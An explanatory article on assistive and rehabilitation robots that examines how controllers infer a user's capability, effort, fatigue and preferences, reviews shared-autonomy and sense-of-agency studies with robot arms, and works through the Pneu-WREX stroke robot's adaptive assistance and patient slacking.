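# Inferred ability, fatigue and stated preference in assistive and rehabilitation robots

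## What a robot can observe about its user, and what it must infer

Assistive and rehabilitation robots help people move or do the moving for them. They include robot arms that a person with paralysis steers to pick up a cup, therapy robots that support a stroke patient's arm through an exercise, and exoskeletons, which are motorized or spring-loaded frames worn over the legs, arms or back. Many of these robots adjust how much they help based on estimates of what the user can do, how hard the user is trying and sometimes how tired the user is. The help a robot gives based on these estimates can differ from the help the user wants, and both can differ from the help that would leave the user better able to move a year later.

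A patient wears a therapy robot on one arm and practises lifting that arm to a shelf. The lift needs a torque (turning force) of 20 newton metres (N m) at the shoulder, about what it takes to hold a 2 kg weight at the end of a one-metre pole. The patient supplies 10 N m, the robot supplies the rest, and the hand reaches the shelf. The patient could be supplying only 10 N m for several reasons. They may be too weak to do more, they may have managed more half an hour ago and be tired now, or they may be letting the robot do the work. They may also want a lower lift that needs only 10 N m, in which case the robot is pushing the arm past the point where they meant to stop.

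### One output, four explanations

*Capability* is the most force, torque or control that a person can produce at a given moment, whether or not they produce it. *Effort* is how much of that capability they put in. A simple model connects the two:

output = the smaller of (capability, chosen effort)

Chosen effort here is the torque, in N m, that the person sets out to produce. *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability for Assist-as-Needed Upper-Limb Robots* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same model to control a wearable arm robot. The user's torque follows what the movement demands up to a ceiling, which is the user's capability. The paper presents this as an approximation; real strength also changes with joint angle and speed.

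With some invented but plausible numbers, the four explanations look like this (all torques in N m):

| Explanation | Capability when rested | Capability now | Chosen effort | Output | Effort as a share of present capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 100% |
| Tired | 25 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 100% |
| Letting the robot do it | 25 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 40% |
| Wants a lower lift | 25 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 40% |

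The output column is the same in every row. An output of 10 shows that capability and chosen effort are both at least 10 and that one of them is exactly 10, but not which one. The height of the hand does not show this either, because the robot makes up any shortfall in output.

The robot of Li and colleagues calculates how much torque its wearer contributes. It measures joint angles and its own motor torque, and from these its software works out how much torque passes between machine and arm. The software then subtracts that from the torque the arm's motion must have required, using a model in which the forearm weighs 1.6% of the wearer's body mass, and counts the remainder as the wearer's contribution. In a patient with stiff muscles, the stiffness would lower the remainder and look like weakness.

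Separating the explanations requires changing the situation. If the therapist asks for the hardest possible push, a cooperative patient will try harder and output will rise to capability. If the robot withdraws its help, a patient who was leaning on it will produce more, while a weak patient will drop the arm. Rest restores a tired muscle but does little for one weakened by a stroke. Asking "were you going for the shelf?" may explain the lower lift. Robots cannot keep stopping mid-movement to run such tests, so designers add other signals, chiefly surface electromyography (sEMG), which records muscle activity through electrodes on the skin and can help a controller estimate capability. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, 2009) notes that the sEMG signal varies with electrode placement and sweat, and that it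 must be recalibrated for each person and each session.

If Li and colleagues' controller inferred lost capability when the user had deliberately changed target, it would give unneeded help. If it inferred a new target when the user had lost capability, it would move its own target to match the sagging arm and withhold help the user needed.

*Fatigue* is a temporary loss of capability caused by activity, while *perceived fatigue* is the feeling of tiredness. *Fatigability and Motor Performance in Special and Clinical Populations* (Zijdewind, Hyngstrom and Hunter, 2021) describes a framework that measures the first as a decline over time in some objective measure of performance and the second through people's ratings of their own sensations. The usual objective measure is the hardest voluntary contraction a person can make. In the experiments reported in *Cerebellar Excitability Regulates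 Physical Fatigue Perception*, that maximum fell after a tiring task and held steady after a control task.

Ordinary output is a poor substitute for that test, because fatigue can build up for a while without changing it. Suppose the patient's capability falls from 25 N m to 21 over a session. The patient can still produce the 20 N m each lift requires, so the movement doesn't change, but each lift now takes 95% of capability instead of 80%. *Perceived Factors That Contributed to Task Termination during Fatiguing Tasks* quotes a definition of fatigue by Enoka and Stuart that covers two stages. First a given force feels like more effort, and eventually the person cannot produce it. A controller that waits for output to fall will detect only the second stage.

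Definitions of effort vary. Steele (2023), in *Can we measure effort in cognitive tasks?*, proposes the ratio of a task's demands to the person's capacity to meet them. When someone lifts alone and succeeds, this gives the same result as the definition above, 20 out of 25, or 80%. When a robot carries half the load, the two definitions give different results unless one first subtracts the robot's share from the demand. The task still demands 80% of the patient's capacity, but the patient is using only 40% of it.

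Low capability may also cause low effort. *Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on effort during a working-memory task* summarises motivation intensity theory, which holds that people exert only as much effort as success requires, and stop trying when the task looks impossible or not worth it. A patient who can produce 10 N m but believes that reaching the shelf takes 20 therefore has a reason to produce only 3. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer quote a stroke patient from one of their studies: "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?" More help could lead such a person to try harder, the opposite of what a designer would expect from the third row of the table.

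### What a preference is about

*Stated preference* is what a user says they want or sets directly, for example with a dial. *Revealed preference* is what an observer infers from behaviour. The simplest rule for inferring it, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), counts X as at least as good as Y for a person if they chose X when Y was available.

Output reveals a preference only between options the patient actually had. A patient who can produce 25 N m but produces 10 could have produced 20 and did not. A patient who can produce only 10 N m never had that option, so the same output reveals no preference between 10 and 20. Inferring preference from output therefore requires knowing the patient's capability, and inferring capability requires knowing how much the patient chose to give. People also often reduce their output without deciding to when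 a robot will do the work, a tendency of the motor system that researchers call slacking. It would be a stretch to say that the patient wants this reduction.

Asking the user avoids some of this, though an answer can also be interpreted in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways to treat answers, either as reports that people make from privileged knowledge of their own minds or as one more piece of behaviour, like pressing a lever.

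Preferences also concern different times. A patient can say "Help me more now" about this lift and "I want to use my arm again" about next year without contradiction. Whether the two preferences conflict is a question of fact, since they do so only if help now reduces what the arm can do later. When they do conflict, the patient's choice can depend on how far away the options are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who would take one apple today over two tomorrow, but who would also, if asked today, choose two apples in 51 days over one in 50. The standard economic model cannot produce that pattern because it discounts the future at a constant rate, but a model in which the rate falls with distance in time can. Similarly, a patient might ask on Sunday for a hard session on Tuesday, then ask the robot for more help on Tuesday.

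How training feels at the time is a weak guide to how much it helps later. In a driving experiment, *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025), learners found assistance aimed at a particular skill more challenging than plain strong assistance. One who received help with steering reported a lot of difficulty and did not feel "like I was better when doing it", but was sure of having improved by the test drives afterwards. This is one person's remark, but it shows how someone asked only how the training felt could turn down help that was working.

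### Replacing, restoring, augmenting

What a robot should do about low effort depends on what it is for. Some robots replace a function that will not return. A person whose spinal cord injury has permanently paralysed the hands may steer a robot arm instead, often by *shared autonomy*, control in which the user's commands and the robot's own commands combine. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the common formula:

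final command = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command

The *arbitration weight* α is the robot's share of control, from 0 (user alone) to 1 (robot alone). If the user's joystick input is 10 cm per second to the left, the robot's planned speed is 4 in the same direction, and α is 0.5, the arm moves left at 7. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a home robot that is controlled by muscle signals but not designed to strengthen those muscles. On the study's last day, tasks took less time with shared autonomy than with direct control, and the workload was comparable.

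Other robots aim to restore a function that may come back, typically after a stroke or a partial spinal cord injury. Their goal is *therapeutic benefit*, the gain in what a person can do later without the robot. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer write that researchers think effort is essential to provoke plasticity, the nervous system's ability to reorganise itself, but add that nobody has extensively verified the reasons for assisting movement at all. Therapists have long given only as much manual help as a patient needs to complete a movement, and robot designers call their version of this *assist-as-needed* control.

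A robot that measures the shortfall in the lift finds 20 − 10 = 10 N m missing in every row of the table and supplies it. If need is measured against capability instead, the weak patient and the tired one need 10 N m, but the patient who is letting the robot do the work needs none, because they can produce 25 N m and the lift takes 20 N m. The patient who wanted a lower lift had no shortfall.

A third purpose is to augment a healthy person, and exoskeletons are the main example. A warehouse worker may wear one to reduce strain on the back, and someone walking may wear one to use less energy. *Deliberate Practice and Motor Learning Principles to Underpin the Design of Training* classifies lumbar belts and such exoskeletons as assisting devices, distinct from devices meant to teach a movement.

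When the person with 25 N m available gives only 10, the meaning depends on what the robot is for. In a therapy session, it is a reason to reduce the help. In the warehouse, it shows that the device works. For somebody with a progressive disease who uses the robot to eat dinner, it may be a sensible way to save strength for the evening. The purpose cannot always be inferred from the device, either. *Pattern-Matched Powered Gait Orthosis Training in Patients with Neurological Gait Impairment* (Yun, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied two motorised leg supports, each able to add up to 20 N m at a joint. Korean regulations class both as assistive robots for paralysis, but the study used them for training.

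### Performance with help and ability without it

A good lift with help is weak evidence of what the patient could do alone, because the robot supplies the effort the patient doesn't. Clinicians call the difference between moving with a device and without it the *orthotic effect*, and the difference between earlier and later unaided movement the *therapeutic effect*. A device can have both. *The orthotic and therapeutic effects following daily community applied functional electrical stimulation* reports a randomised trial in children with cerebral palsy who used an electrical stimulator that lifts the foot during walking. Their toes cleared the ground better with it on, and after eight weeks, with the stimulator off, they had better balance and mobility scores and less spasticity than the control group.

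Performance with and without a device can also change in opposite directions. In the trial by Yun and colleagues, 31 people completed six sessions with the knee and ankle device. The distance they could walk in six minutes without it rose from 205.5 to 227.7 metres, while the distance with it decreased from 237.1 to 233.0. The decrease is too small to matter clinically, and without a control group, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the device. But a clinic that had measured only the six-minute distance with the device would have recorded no progress. Over ten metres, the same patients became faster both with and without the device.

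Assistance can also make a user seem less able. At the start, the 39 people who trained with the hip device walked 300 metres without it and 275 metres with it, so the assisted test understated their ability.

A larger experiment shows that help can hide a failure to learn. In *Interaction with a reactive partner improves learning in contrast to passive guidance*, Ivanova, Eden and colleagues (2022) had 180 participants follow a moving target by turning a handle with the wrist. Some worked alone, some with a human or robot partner that reacted to their movements, and some with a virtual spring that pulled them along the correct path. With the stiffest spring, people tracked the target almost perfectly from the first connected trial. A week later, on a new path and without any connection, those who had trained with guidance made larger errors than those who had trained with partners. Learning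 a tracking task differs considerably from recovering after a stroke, but the spring, like a therapy robot that helps too much, produced the movement for the learner.

The user may not see this happening either. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, point out that people under blended control may credit a good result to their own wrong input. They tested 60 people, mostly university students, on racing and parking in driving simulators, and scored assisted and unassisted driving separately. Ordinary blended control, with α at 0.8, kept collisions low during practice but did little for unassisted skill. A version that steered learners towards situations where they had most to gain produced up to seven times the improvement. On the race track, people who practised without help cut their lap times most, but had more than twice as many collisions during practice.

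## Robot arms whose users want more control than the robot would give them

In the driving simulators, ordinary blending held the software's share of control constant at 0.8. Assistive robot arms usually vary that share from moment to moment, and some users lower it even when more help would finish the task sooner. These arms reach and grasp for people who have lost the ability to do so themselves. A typical arm attaches to a power wheelchair and ends in a gripper, which the user steers with a joystick.

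Steering is slow because the gripper can move in more ways than the joystick can. The gripper slides along three axes and turns about three more, while the joystick has two axes, or three for users who can twist it. Users therefore switch between modes, with one to slide the gripper across the table, another to raise it and another to turn the wrist. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a man with access to an arm that had no automation, who estimated that picking up one piece of fruit and bringing it to his mouth would take him about 45 minutes.

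### What blending does to a command

Many of these arms blend the user's command with the software's, and α is the software's share. When the two commands point in different directions, blending changes the arm's direction as well as its speed. Suppose the user pushes the joystick to move the arm left at 10 cm per second, while the software, which has picked the cup straight ahead as the goal, commands 10 cm per second forward. At an α of 0.25, the arm moves 7.5 cm per second to the left and 2.5 forward, about 18 degrees away from where the user pushed. At 0.75, it moves 2.5 to the left and 7.5 forward, about 72 degrees away.

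The table gives the angle between the user's push and the arm's movement for two commands of equal size:

| α | Commands 90 degrees apart | Commands 20 degrees apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° |
| 0.25 | 18° | 5° |
| 0.5 | 45° | 10° |
| 0.75 | 72° | 15° |
| 1 | 90° | 20° |

A user who already steers within 20 degrees of the robot's direction loses little control at any setting of α. Someone whose commands disagree with the robot's, because they find the joystick hard to control or want something other than the cup, loses far more at the same setting.

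Designers often make α depend on the software's confidence that it has identified the user's goal, as Dragan and Srinivasa proposed in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, used a function with three settings. These are the confidence below which the robot gives no help, the higher confidence at which help reaches its maximum, and that maximum. Between the two confidence levels, α rises linearly. If help starts at a confidence of 0.3 and reaches a maximum of 0.8 at a confidence of 0.7, then a confidence of 0.5 gives an α of 0.4.

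Their software calculates a confidence score for each object on the table, based on how close the gripper is to it and how closely the user's command matches the one the robot would issue to reach it. The software assumes the object with the highest score is the goal. Because accurate steering raises the score, it brings more help, and a user whose hand shakes gets less until the gripper comes close to an object.

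Confidence in the goal also doesn't show how much help the person would like. After a user study, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) concluded in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* that the blend of user and robot control should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on the particular user.

### Less effort without more satisfaction

In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012) compared manual and automatic control of a robot arm over three weeks. The ten participants had been living with spinal cord injuries for almost 17 years on average, and most could not pick up any of the six test objects unaided. They were randomly assigned to manual or automatic control and practised for one to two hours a week, using the arm to fetch household objects from a counter-height shelf and a shelf near the floor. The manual group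 commanded each movement and rotation of the gripper. The automatic group clicked on an object in a camera picture, and the arm grasped it.

By the end of the three weeks, the two groups took similar times. The automatic group needed significantly less effort but was not correspondingly more satisfied. The manual group had improved markedly, cutting its average time and the number of commands it issued, while the automatic group's results had mainly become less variable.

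In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, an earlier paper on the same trial, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues report satisfaction scores from a questionnaire about a device's effect on the user's life. On its scale of −3 to +3, the automatic group averaged 2.00 and the manual group 2.19. The difference is small compared with the standard deviation within the automatic group (0.67), and a trial of ten people cannot establish that manual control satisfies users more. Each person used only one mode, so no one chose between them. Still, the large saving in effort brought no visible gain in satisfaction.

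It also suggests a reason. In the automatic group, people who had to click more often were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.90), while in the manual group the link was weak (−0.30). Kim and colleagues concluded that users tolerate a decline in their own performance more readily than a decline in the machine's. Each correlation comes from only a handful of people, so this explanation is tentative at best. In exit interviews, participants saw the benefits of automation but also said they liked being in charge.

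### Users who set the blend themselves

Gopinath and colleagues let users adjust the blend by asking for changes. Of their 17 participants, 4 had spinal cord injuries and 13 had no injury. Participants used the arm to reach for a mug or a box, and to reach for bowls with a spoon attached to the arm. Each person first drove the arm with no help and then at three preset levels, so they had tried a range of help before stating a preference. They then asked aloud for changes, and an operator adjusted the settings. "More" raised the maximum α and lowered both confidence thresholds, at first by 0.1 each, so that help began earlier and could be stronger. "Little more" changed the settings by half as much. If a person asked for more and then immediately for less, the operator halved the step to keep the setting from swinging back and forth. Tuning took ten minutes on average.

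Each participant tuned the arm for two tasks, for 34 rounds in total. In 7 rounds, the chosen setting was slower than maximum help by at least one standard error (a measure of how much an average varies by chance), and in 14 it required more mode switches. Gopinath and colleagues took this as evidence that people were not simply minimising time or effort, and that some gave up performance to keep control.

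The 7 slower rounds are weak support for that. If the chosen setting and maximum help had been equally fast, random variation would still have produced a gap of that size in roughly a fifth of rounds, or about 7 of 34. The second task provides better evidence. Participants started it with the setting they had chosen for the first task and could change it again. The uninjured participants reduced the help further, and their performance got worse.

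The participants with spinal cord injuries instead increased the help for the second task, and they became faster and switched modes less. So the clearest case in this study of people trading performance for control comes from uninjured participants, who do not need the arm. Four injured participants are too few to generalize from, but their choices are a reason for caution about studies that recruit only uninjured people.

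Robot feeding is another test, because the user's control consists mostly of making decisions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had ten people with impaired mobility try a robot that picked up fruit with a fork. In its low-autonomy mode, the user chose whether the fork went in straight or tilted, how the robot brought the bite to the mouth, and when it approached. In the partly automatic modes, the robot took over one of these decisions. The researchers also staged errors, such as failing to pick up the food, to see how much mistakes would put people off.

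Participants showed no statistically significant preference between the levels of autonomy. They considered the low-autonomy mode more work than the full automation they had tried earlier, and automating one decision did not noticeably reduce the work. Their ratings leaned towards low autonomy when the alternative made errors, although on average they said they would accept a failed pick-up about 30% of the time. Eight more people who watched videos of the robot gave similar answers. Other researchers have cited this study as showing a tendency to prefer more effort and more control, which is more than its statistics support.

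Even in the low-autonomy mode, the robot planned and made every movement. One participant, paralysed from the top of the neck down, disliked being asked at each step and wanted to give a single command instead. He had little use for control over the angle of the fork, but he did want to control how fast the robot moved towards his face.

A more recent study with disabled users, *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2025), found an almost even split. Twelve participants made popcorn and fetched a drink with a robot arm. The user and the robot took turns controlling the arm instead of having their commands blended. The user drove the arm near an object until a circle appeared on a touchscreen, then tapped it to have the robot do the precise part, such as gripping a handle. Participants also did both tasks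 entirely by joystick.

Shared control roughly halved the median workload rating, from 50 to 25 out of 100 for the popcorn task and from 40 to 23 for the drink task. People opened the cabinet door in 39% of attempts with the joystick alone and in every attempt with shared control. Six participants preferred shared control, five preferred the joystick and one liked both. Those who chose the joystick valued the control and flexibility, and several wanted to get faster so they could beat the automatic system. Those who chose shared control liked not having to think through every step, especially when tired or distracted.

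The order of the trials may have influenced the split. Shared control always came first, so people had already practised the tasks when they reached the joystick. The researchers originally planned to randomise the order within a single six-hour session, but the session exhausted the first five participants. They excluded those participants' results and redesigned the study around two shorter visits.

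### The feeling of being in control

Psychologists call the experience of causing events through one's own actions the *sense of agency*. According to the comparator model, an influential account of it, people compare the result they expected from an action with the result they get, and feel less in control when the two noticeably differ. On this account, how much control users feel they lose through blending depends on the angle in the table above, as when a user expects the arm to go left and it goes mostly forward.

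Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people from the general population, more than half of them aged 18 to 24, steer a robot arm to a can. α was fixed at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and participants didn't know which. They then rated statements about, for example, whether the arm had moved as they wanted. Ratings fell as α rose. People could generally tell two settings apart once their α values differed by about 0.2.

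Raising α shortened the gripper's path and weakened the user's sense of agency, so the grasps that felt most under the user's control also tended to have the longest paths (correlation 0.52). This does not mean that feeling in control makes people steer badly, since α affected both the path and the sense of agency. Some grasps with a high α still had a nearly straight path and an agency rating above neutral, so the trade-off is not fixed.

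The software in this experiment always had the correct goal, and the arm moved only while the user pushed the joystick, so even at an α of 1 the user decided when it started and stopped. A robot that picks the wrong object or moves unprompted might reduce the user's sense of agency more.

Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could continuously calculate the angle between the user's command and the command it executes, as a rough indicator of lost agency. The angle was larger in the grasps that people rated as less under their control. However, it would not reflect the other things that influence whether people judge an outcome to be their own doing, and it cannot show whether a user resents being corrected or is grateful for it.

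In the second part of the experiment, participants set α themselves with a dial, which they could turn before or during a grasp. Each made 8 grasps, 192 in all, and the researchers told them that speed did not matter. The average α was at or near 0.5 in 53.6% of the trials, around 1 in 20.3%, and 0 in 4.7%. Participants did not touch the dial during two-thirds of the trials.

The dial started every trial at 0.5. Many participants may have left it there because turning it was a distraction, so the large group in the middle is weak evidence of what people want. The trials at the extremes are more informative because participants had to move the dial to get there, and about four times as many ended near full help as at none. People who reported feeling less in control at high α still chose it fairly often. The participants were mostly young and were not people who would use such an arm, and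 Collier and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to disabled users.

*Brain-controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload with users* (Setionago, 2026) describes another experiment with healthy adults. Thirty participants worked in pairs to direct two robots around a virtual kitchen, using brain signals, muscle signals and eye movements. Full automation was the fastest and least tiring mode, but it left people feeling less in control. Under shared autonomy, users made the main choices and the robots did the navigating. This mode succeeded in 80% of tasks, against 66.7% for full automation, because the eye tracker was more accurate than the noisy brain signals. Users who want more control therefore do not always have to accept a lower success rate.

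The effect of help on agency also depends on its timing and on who set the robot up. In *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, researchers used a motor to tighten a prosthetic grip when an object slipped. The help weakened users' sense of agency, but less so when it arrived after 400 or 500 milliseconds, about when the user would have reacted. With that delay, a few participants didn't notice the help and thought they had made the correction themselves. This is pleasant for the user, but the same mistake can hold back learners in shared-control driving.

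In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), participants rated imagined household robots at four levels of autonomy. A robot that the user had programmed preserved the user's sense of agency well, even though it acted on its own. Involving a third party in programming or operating the robot affected the sense of agency. People wanted more direct control over risky jobs, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies. For some users, deciding in advance what the robot does may therefore replace steering it.

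### Inferring difficulty from the joystick

None of these systems measures how able the user is. Confidence in the goal, for example, depends on direction and distance. In *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) looked for signs of difficulty that a robot could calculate during use, so that it could increase help when needed. Twenty people, 8 of them with spinal cord injuries, did household tasks such as opening a drawer, scooping cereal and unscrewing a jar. Each person used three controls: a joystick, a switch worked by sipping and puffing air, and a set of sensors around the head. After each task, they rated how hard it had been.

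The researchers then compared the ratings with what they had recorded. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

| Sign | People with spinal cord injury | Uninjured people |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of commands | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Number of mode switches | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Smoothness of commands | −0.37 | −0.48 |
| Smoothness of the gripper's path | −0.47 | −0.65 |
| Time taken | 0.29 | 0.55 |

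People who found a task hard tended to issue more frequent, jerkier commands and to move the gripper less smoothly. Variation in heart rate had no clear relationship with difficulty. Every sign of difficulty in the table was weaker in the injured group, the people the robot is for. Even the best one, smoothness of the gripper's path, accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in their difficulty ratings (0.47² = 0.22).

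A person may also find a task hard for reasons other than low capability, such as a sip-and-puff switch that offers one direction at a time, tiredness, or an awkward choice of object. The type of control strongly affected most of the signs of difficulty, so a robot that compared a sip-and-puff user with a joystick user would mistake a difference in controls for difficulty. Nejati Javaremi and Argall recommend taking the control into account and using data from people with the relevant impairment. They did not build a robot that acts on the signs, so their study doesn't show whether users would welcome the extra help.

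### Helping more when the user struggles

The proposal is to raise α when these signs suggest that the user is struggling. In Kim and colleagues' trial, users in the manual group took longer and issued more commands in their early sessions than in their later ones. Both are signs of difficulty, so a robot following this rule would have increased its help early on and made some of the movements the users were learning to make. The group might then never have caught up with the automatic arm. The trial did not test this, because nobody in it received blended help, but learners in the driving simulators gained little unassisted skill from blending at 0.8.

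Reducing the help again as the signs fade would not fully solve the problem, because the help itself changes the signs. Suppose a beginner needs 40 commands to fetch a can alone and 20 with α at 0.6. Two weeks later, the user may be able to do it alone in 25, but the robot still counts 20 commands at 0.6 and so leaves α unchanged. To detect any improvement, the robot would have to lower α for a few attempts and count again, just as a therapist withdraws support to learn what a patient's arm can do.

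Srivastava and colleagues' driving software uses almost the reverse of the rule. They estimated how much a learner could gain from each situation by comparing how well people did there with and without help, and scored it from 0 to 1. The software multiplies α by one minus that score. If α is 0.8, a score of 0.1 reduces it to 0.72, and a score of 0.75 reduces it to 0.2. The software therefore reduces help most where people do much worse alone, which is where a rule based on struggling would add it. Situations so hard that even assisted learners fail score low, so the software keeps most of the help there.

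Their experiments lasted only about an hour. The method also needs records of people attempting the same task with and without help. For the parking task, the researchers collected 272 such attempts from 17 beginners. Such records would be much harder to gather for robot arms, because each user's impairment and controls are different.

How much this matters depends on how useful the skill is to the user. Steering a robot arm well does not bring back the use of a hand, but it helps when the automation fails. In Styler and colleagues' kitchen study, the automatic mode failed once because sunlight kept the camera from detecting a marker, and once because the planned path ran into the table. Some participants preferred the joystick partly because it still worked when the automatic system could not find a path.

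Practice will not help everyone enough to be worth it. If eating a piece of fruit takes 45 minutes, practice seems unlikely to bring that close to the minute and a half that an average feeding trial took, and a person with a progressive disease may lose ability faster than they gain skill. A person's preferences can also change from day to day. One participant in the kitchen study said that the automatic mode would matter most on days when he was not feeling his best.

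## A stroke arm robot that learned what its patients could not do

A robot can check whether its user still needs help by withdrawing some of it, and Pneu-WREX, an arm robot for people who have had a stroke, does this continuously. Its software lets the force fade whenever the patient's hand is close to where it should be, and builds it up again when the hand starts to sag. Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, compared the robot with and without this fading. Without it, the robot ended up carrying nearly all the weight of the arm, even for patients who could do much of the lifting themselves.

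Pneu-WREX is a light frame worn along the arm and driven by compressed air. It can push with about 40 N, enough to hold up 4 kg, and a spring balances the frame's weight. The patient sits with the forearm in a cuff and looks at a screen, where one cursor shows the hand's position and another shows the target to follow.

### A soft spring and a learned map

Wolbrecht and colleagues made the robot soft, so that it pulls the hand towards the target like a weak spring. A stiff robot could keep the hand on target by dragging it along the path, but they expected this to make poor therapy because the patient would not have to do anything and would have no errors to learn from.

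A weak spring cannot hold up an arm by itself. An earlier paper on the same robot, by Wolbrecht, Chan, Le and colleagues (2007), *Real-Time Computer Modeling of Weakness Following Stroke Optimizes Robotic Assistance*, gives the arithmetic. An average arm weighs about 25 N. A spring as soft as a therapist's relaxed grip, at 70 N per metre, would stretch by 25/70 = 0.36 metres before it held that weight, so the hand would hang 36 cm below the target. The software has to supply most of the lifting force in advance, using an estimate of how much this patient needs at this point in space:

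robot's force = learned force for this position − K_P × position error − K_D × velocity error

The errors are the hand's actual position and velocity minus the desired ones, so a hand below the target gets an upward push. K_P sets the strength of the spring, and K_D sets the strength of a damper that keeps the arm from bouncing.

The software stores the learned force on a grid of 120 points, 10 cm apart, in the space in front of the patient. Each point has three numbers, one for the force to add in each direction, and the software blends the numbers from nearby points as the hand moves. Wolbrecht and colleagues define the result as the force that the movement requires minus the force that the patient contributes. It should be near zero for a healthy arm and all the force the movement requires for a completely paralysed one.

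The 360 stored numbers change while the patient moves. If â is the list of numbers and Y is the matrix of blending weights at the hand's present position, the learned force is Yâ and the update rule is:

rate of change of â = −Γ⁻¹Yᵀs − f Yᵀ(YYᵀ)⁻¹Yâ

The first term corrects errors. The quantity s combines the velocity and position errors, and Γ sets how quickly the map responds. When the hand lags below the target, the stored upward force around that point grows.

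The second term makes the learned force decay at the forgetting rate f, which the researchers set at 0.1 per second. If the error stayed at zero, the force would shrink by about a tenth every second and fall to 37% of its starting value after ten seconds. The matrices in this term select the smallest change to the stored numbers that produces this decay, so the map loses little of what it has stored for places far from the hand.

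In practice, the error does not stay at zero, because the arm sags as the force shrinks. The learned force settles at the level where corrections replace it as fast as it decays. Maintaining 30 N of help means replacing 3 N every second, which requires a small permanent error, so patients who need more help have slightly larger errors. Without the decay, the force can settle at any value that leaves no error, including one that carries the entire arm.

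The researchers set the forgetting rate, f, by testing volunteers who kept their arms relaxed. They raised f slowly until the robot could no longer bring the arm into a target 2.5 cm across, then used the highest value that still worked. The robot can therefore bring a patient's arm to the target even if the patient makes no effort.

### Eleven patients, with and without the decay

All 11 participants in the 2008 study had had a stroke at least six months earlier. In the first experiment, they followed a target to seven positions spread over an area 55 cm wide and 13 cm high. Without help, this was so hard that the researchers asked for only one attempt at each position. With help, all 11 participants reached every position.

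The second experiment measured how much of the lifting the robot did. Patients moved the hand back and forth 20 times between two targets 30 cm apart at chest height, with the forgetting rate set at 0 and at 0.1. In one condition, they tried to move throughout. In another, they relaxed for the first five movements, so that the robot learned to carry the limp arm, and then began to take part.

When the patients tried throughout and the robot had no decay, its upward force started at zero and rose slowly to about the level it needed for a limp arm. Over the last two movements, it supported nearly 100% of the arm's weight at every level of impairment. With the decay, the help fell linearly as the Fugl-Meyer score rose. This is a clinical score of arm movement after stroke that runs from 0 (no function) to 66 (no impairment). The tracking error was larger than without the decay, but stayed under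 2 cm.

Wolbrecht and colleagues call the patients' behaviour slacking. The patients who relaxed first and then joined in show how a robot can keep doing too much of the work. Without the decay, its force stayed high after they began to try. The hand was already on target, so the software had no error from which to detect that the patient could now do more. The learned force would have come down only if the patient had pushed the hand above the target, so a patient who wanted to work harder would have had to make the movement worse.

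The robot's map therefore records what patients did not do, which includes more than what they could not do. The decay reduces that difference. The Fugl-Meyer score comes from a separate clinical examination, so the match between score and help is good evidence that the robot with decay was responding to real differences in ability. But this is a trend across 11 people, and it doesn't show that any one of them was working at the limit of their capability. The map also changes within seconds, so it would adjust to a loss of force from tiredness as readily as to one from slacking.

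The study did not test therapeutic benefit. The 2007 paper describes one woman, 11 years after her stroke, who trained with the robot for three hours a week over eight weeks. Her Fugl-Meyer score rose from 27 to 30, but there was no comparison patient, so the gain cannot be credited to the decay. The 2008 paper proposes testing whether effort improves recovery by having two groups make the same movements with different forgetting rates, so that only their effort would differ. The clinical trials provide separate evidence on that question.

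### Two learners lifting one load

The patients had been told to lift, so it is odd that the robot took over. A small calculation shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to stop lifting.

Suppose a person and a robot lift a load of 40 N together, again and again. The person supplies h and the robot supplies r, and the shortfall is whatever part of the 40 N is still missing. After each lift, both adjust by the same rule:

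next force = f × present force + 0.2 × shortfall

Here f is a *forgetting factor*, the share of the force that carries over to the next lift. Unlike with the forgetting rate above, a higher value means less forgetting. A factor of 1 means no forgetting, and a factor of 0.9 means the force drops by a tenth at each lift unless a shortfall renews it.

Suppose the person keeps 0.9 of their force from one lift to the next and the robot keeps all of its force, like Pneu-WREX without its decay. Both start at zero, so the first shortfall is 40 N and each adds a fifth of it, 8 N. After five lifts, the person is supplying 14.6 N and the robot 19.4 N. The shortfall is now only 6 N, which adds 1.2 N to the person's force on the next lift, while forgetting removes 1.5 N. From then on, the person's force falls with each lift, and the robot makes up for the loss and never reduces its own force. The person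 supplies 8 N after 20 lifts, 2 N after 50, and eventually nothing, with the robot supplying all 40 N.

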